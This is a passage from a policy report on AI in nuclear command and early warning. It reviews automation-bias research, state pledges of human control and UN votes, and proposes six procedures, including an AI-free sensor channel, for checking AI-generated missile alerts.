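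Training helps with some errors. In Skitka's crew experiment, some participants learned what automation bias is and how to guard against it. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had ordinary training. Telling people they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. None of the training reduced the number of events people missed when the aid was silent.

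Trainers could plant errors in a system's answers for trainees to find. The evidence for doing so is indirect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that human–AI teams did better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right. Operators of reliable software rarely get to learn from its mistakes in ordinary work. If a system were wrong in one alert out of 1,000, an officer who handled 200 alerts a year would see a mistake about once every five years. Planted errors could supply the missing practice, but trainers would have to keep them off live equipment to avoid a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

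Displaying the machine's uncertainty has had disappointing results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how human-machine teams performed relative to their better member. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is an easier standard. *Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile such results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task.

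The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. A warning display would make mistakes easier to correct if it let an officer reject an alert as easily as accept it and showed the satellite and radar readings beside the score.

### From students to trained crews

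Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Missile-warning crews differ from them in ways that could make crews better or worse at checking a machine's answer. Crews know their equipment and rehearse for false alarms. The results for experienced pathologists and West Point cadets suggest that expertise and military education can reduce over-reliance. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants. Experiments with crowdworkers may therefore understate what trained people can achieve with AI.

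However, crews spend years with systems that are nearly always right, and an alarm could put them under far more stress than any laboratory experiment would. Cadets also differ from serving officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, but measured what shaped their trust in AI rather than how well they caught its mistakes.

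Some of the best evidence on experienced crews comes from studies of professional pilots, though it is old. Mosier, Skitka and Heers exposed pilots to automation failures in airline-type cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way. Some pilots also remembered seeing signals that had not been there. An officer on an assessment conference could likewise sincerely report a confirmation that no instrument had shown, so the others would need to see the reading themselves.

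There is even less evidence on omission errors. The aircraft test measured only how cadets responded to advice, so they had no chance to make an omission error. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A crew may therefore learn to question a false alert and still fail to notice a real launch that the software did not flag.

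## Rules and procedures proposed for AI-supported decisions

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command mostly by promising to keep people in control. A government can keep this promise even when an officer approves a machine's mistake, so the promise protects against error only if it specifies which steps need a person and what that person must check.

### What states have promised

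In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the leader's choice, but not the warning before it or the launch after it. The United States made a broader promise in May 2026, in its national report for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Informing includes warnings, assessments and advice, and executing includes the order and the launch crews.

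Under the 2024 statement, software could detect an attack, judge it genuine and draft the only option presented, as long as the leader made the choice. The 2026 wording also requires human involvement in the warning and the launch, but one officer who approved a combined score without seeing any sensor data might be enough. The Biden administration's 2022 version covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision. The 2026 wording omits that phrase, so officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical, but they could argue that one person somewhere in the process satisfies the promise.

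| Commitment | What it covers | What AI could arguably still do |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Anything that officials do not consider critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Assess the attack and draft the options |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Produce the warning behind the decision |
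| China's arms control white paper, 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" for humans, and human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Much of the work before a launch |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Any task that leaves the last word to a person |
| US NPT report, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Produce an alert that one person approves |

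Section 1638 states a policy but gives crews no procedure to follow. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no later American law on the subject and no entry for Israel or North Korea. India's position is close to the Biden–Xi statement. India's delegate told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

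None of these commitments specifies how many people must check a warning, what evidence they must see or what happens if they disagree. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. Even the meaning of NC3 varies. In China the term refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American definition includes warning and planning, so both governments could promise human control of NC3 and mean different things.

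### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in NC3 proposed by Mexico. In it, states demand "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems as a whole, which is broader than control over one decision. They also urge nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems able to "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not binding, and it lets states withhold details for national security.

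The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. Its preamble nevertheless cites earlier pledges by four nuclear-armed states.

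According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. The delegate also wanted nuclear states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The complaint about definitions is fair, but Russia has also opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, and its own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no more precise.

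France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore research school. The preamble does mention benefits, but mostly for verifying disarmament. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Japan shared this concern and also abstained, while Australia voted in favour but said it would have liked more balance. Pakistan thought that the resolution neglected risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states manage their systems. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning about "a global governance regime", which was an objection to a separate resolution on military AI in general.

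Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text didn't specify how to ensure human control over nuclear weapons and wasn't concrete enough about the follow-up work.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but that year's reported votes and talks mostly concerned other matters. In October, 150 countries backed a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, with seven against and 25 abstaining. The resolution noted that the NPT conference in May had failed to reach consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A resolution on autonomous weapons has the support of 163 states, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But Associated Press' *Nations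 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that talks on such weapons ended in November with only an agreement to keep talking.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. Their declaration mentions early-warning systems, where an AI error could do damage long before a leader makes a decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The declaration therefore does not bind any of them.

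### Reviews and tests

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One way to start is a failsafe review, in which experts search a nuclear system for ways it could cause an accidental, unauthorised or mistaken launch. Jeane Kirkpatrick led a commission that carried out such a review in 1992, and its advice led the Navy to lock up submarine launch keys.

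NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* describes a later American review as the first since the end of the Cold War. The fact sheet calls for outside experts, congressional oversight, and policies that give commanders more time to evaluate a warning. NTI's main concern was hacking, but a review of AI would also have to establish whether software can discard a track before anyone sees it, and whether one model handles both satellite and radar data. A single review would soon be out of date, because updating a model can change how it behaves.

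The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes regular tests of software together with its operators, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would also simulate attacks on the models. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would run the programme, and the AI office would join the council that approves requirements for nuclear weapons. The tests could provide evidence of how good trained crews are at noticing a machine's errors, which experiments with students cannot provide.

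### A limit on the risk itself

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear states agree on an outcome, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year, and leave each state to decide how to achieve it. Their model is the regulation of American nuclear power stations, for which the regulator set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates this approach with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device.

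To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist once a year. Other equipment fails to correct the false warning 1 time in 100, people who check the sensor data miss the error 1 time in 20, and leaders who receive the warning launch 1 time in 10. The yearly risk is 1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. If the people checking see only the AI's output and miss half of such errors, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000.

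Real inputs would be hard to find, because there is no count of how often leaders launch on a convincing false alarm, as there is of failed pumps and valves in reactors. Experience alone could not prove compliance either, since establishing the limit with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The lowest yearly risk of inadvertent war in Barrett and colleagues' range is 0.02 per cent, which is 2,000 times the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but argue that trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Their method is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying one as safe.

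### Limits on what AI may do

A simpler rule would bar AI from specified functions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who thought the risk depended greatly on where AI was used, with less danger in weapons research and potentially extreme danger in decision support. Policy options from the meeting include clear limits on AI in launch-related functions and measures against "function creep", in which a tool meant for a minor task is gradually used for a sensitive one. Participants also wanted AI companies to rule out the use of their systems in launch authority.

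An inspector with access to the system can check a ban on a named function more easily than a promise of "meaningful" control. Saltini and Pan reply that fixed prohibitions create a false sense of security and do not evolve with the technology. A ban that covered only launching would also not address the problem of bad evidence, so it would need to extend to earlier steps, such as deleting a track that no person has seen or giving officers a combined score in place of the satellite and radar readings.

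To contain errors, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends firebreaks that separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. American officers already do this when they brief the president, so the proposal is partly a warning against automating the step during modernisation. The association also wants new equipment to keep the old system's layers of human oversight and leave out unnecessary software functions. A firebreak prevents an alert from automatically becoming an order, but a person can still pass on a false alert.

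Kimball suggests that nuclear states discuss automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Engineers could fairly easily specify a launch signal as an action to block, but they could hardly specify every misleading summary. A project described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* aims to develop a list of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises and ask experts whether the measures would work outside the United States.

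Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to report incidents. Until June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by equipment faults, which shows why such reporting matters. If officers recorded their judgement before seeing the software's score, auditors could count how often they changed it afterwards and check whether the changes were right. This would give crews an ongoing measure of their automation bias.

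### A two-person rule for face recognition

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), an organisation using a high-risk AI system to identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd with a database, may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can do without the second person where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The Act doesn't apply at all to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

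The rule is a valuable model for nuclear warning because it specifies how many people must check an output, which output they must check, and that they must be qualified. But it does not require the two people to use different evidence. Two officers comparing the same blurred photographs could make the same mistake, as could two missile-warning officers looking at the same fused display. The exception for police suggests that governments would seek exemptions from a nuclear rule where speed matters most.

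### Six requirements for checking an alert

A warning crew would need more specific procedures than any of these proposals provide. Past false alarms and experiments on human checking suggest six requirements.

At least one channel should be free of AI, meaning that no trained model filters, ranks, combines or describes the data between the sensor and the officer. Rule-based software could stay, because engineers can trace what it does. The direct sensor lines that exposed the false alarm of November 1979 are a precedent. The channel should carry both satellite and radar data, because otherwise officers would receive one of the two only through a model.

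Officers who assess an AI alert also need access to the raw data behind it. Nobody could read everything the sensors produce during an alarm, so the display would have to show the readings for each suspected missile. Other staff could regularly check a sample of the tracks the software rejected. Of these checks, only this one is meant to catch launches the software misses.

If the military uses several models, separate teams should build them from different data, and satellites and radars should not share a model. Using different suppliers is not enough, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Testers would have to measure how often the models fail together.

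Each officer should write down a judgement before seeing the software's score or hearing colleagues, so that early doubts stay on record. Experimental support for this is only modest.

A named officer should be free to declare an alert "unconfirmed". This officer would state how many separate sources supported the alert and which had yet to report. Unlike the second person in some launch bills, the officer would have no veto over the president. The officer should not be the commander who recommends a response, and would need a deputy and protection from punishment for a doubt that turned out to be wrong.

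The last requirement is a safe default for when the checks give conflicting results. The alert would stay unconfirmed, nobody would recommend a launch based on it, and sensor monitoring would continue. An unconfirmed alert could justify reversible steps, such as getting senior officials on the phone, but not an attack on another country's satellites.

### One alert, minute by minute

Suppose that on a quiet morning sunlight reflects off clouds above a Russian missile field. A model that was updated the night before processes the infrared data and mistakes the reflections for three ICBMs.

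| Minutes after the supposed launch | What happens | Status of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reports three missiles with a score of 94 per cent; the AI-free channel carries the same infrared readings to another site | New |
| 1 to 3 | An officer at each site studies the readings without seeing the score; one records low confidence, the other medium; a separately built model gives 40 per cent | New |
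| 3 to 4 | The scores appear and the conference begins; the named officer reports that only infrared supports the alert and that radar evidence is due from minute 10 | Unconfirmed |
| 4 to 9 | Officers tell the president this; staff find no launch notice, send Moscow a question and learn of the software update | Unconfirmed |
| 10 to 15 | Radar crews using an AI-free display see nothing, although missiles from that field should have come into view | Contradicted |
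| 15 to 30 | Nobody recommends a launch; the sensors keep watching, and no warheads explode | Closed |
| Following days | Engineers remove the update, and auditors receive the recorded judgements | Under review |

With the invented error rates used earlier, the first alarm would mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack in calm times, and the lack of a radar detection would lower that chance to about 1 in 10,000. If a faulty model also processed the radar data, it might report the same three missiles at minute 12. The radar display that works without AI would still show no missiles, so the alert would remain unconfirmed.

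In a real attack, the same steps would cause little or no delay, because officers would do most of them while waiting for the radar. The alert would be confirmed between minutes 10 and 15. In Blair's timeline, the president would then have two to seven minutes left to decide.

Other attacks leave less time. The next table assumes that the president wants to launch the silo missiles before they are hit.

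| Check | When the result arrives | Missile from Russia, 30 minutes | Submarine missile, 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers judge the raw infrared data | About minute 3 | Fits | Fits, but uses a quarter of the flight time |
| A second model assesses the data | Seconds after the first | Fits | Fits |
| Staff look for a launch notice | Within a few minutes | Fits | Probably fits |
| Radar confirms or contradicts | Minute 5.5 to 15, depending on the attack and the estimate | Fits, but may leave only two minutes | May come too late |
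| The other government replies in writing | Possibly an hour | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Sensors look for nuclear explosions | When warheads would arrive | Does not fit | Does not fit |

All six checks fit in the time available if the president can wait and rely on submarines to retaliate. For countries that are closer together, almost none may fit unless their leaders can also wait. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. No officer could study raw data, record a judgement and join a conference in that time. To protect itself, Pakistan would need a policy of not responding with nuclear weapons until it knew what had hit it.

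Kimball recommends moving away from postures of prompt nuclear counterattack, but Su and colleagues think states are holding on to them more firmly. They suggest that shared concern about launching on AI-generated warnings could create an opportunity for an agreement.

### Objections

The first objection to a second channel is its cost. It needs its own equipment, and each post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so four new posts would take about 20. The expense is small beside the nearly $1 trillion that the Federation of American Scientists cites for operating and modernising American nuclear forces over ten years. Keeping an existing sensor line should also be cheaper than rebuilding it later. Maintaining skills may be harder than finding the money, since officers who rarely read raw data will forget how.

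Military planners may also object that rivals will use AI to act faster. Most of the checks run in parallel and take a few minutes at most, so the serious delay comes from waiting for radar, which the United States already values in practice. Some delay may even be useful. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, can help calm a crisis.

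A harder problem is that an enemy could exploit the safe default by jamming the AI-free channel, which might keep a real attack "unconfirmed" until the silo missiles were lost. The attacker would gain much less if submarines could still retaliate, but a country without forces that could survive an attack might reasonably reject the default. It could still adopt the other five requirements.

Secrecy limits what governments can publish, especially about detection thresholds. But a government could disclose that it keeps an AI-free channel and how many people assess an alert without revealing what its sensors can detect. Auditors with security clearances could examine the rest and report to legislators in private. The public would have to trust them, as it already must with other parts of NC3.

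Other states could not easily verify whether a state followed these rules. Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify pledges of human control, and inspectors who saw the right software one day could not know what would be running the next. Exchanging procedures or holding joint exercises would provide some evidence, though a state could follow one procedure in an exercise and another in a crisis.

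This objection is strong against a treaty that depends on mutual compliance, but weaker against acting alone. A false alarm in American software endangers the United States whatever Russia or China has promised. Without waiting for an agreement, the United States could therefore keep an AI-free channel, have officers record their judgements first, and appoint someone to say "unconfirmed".
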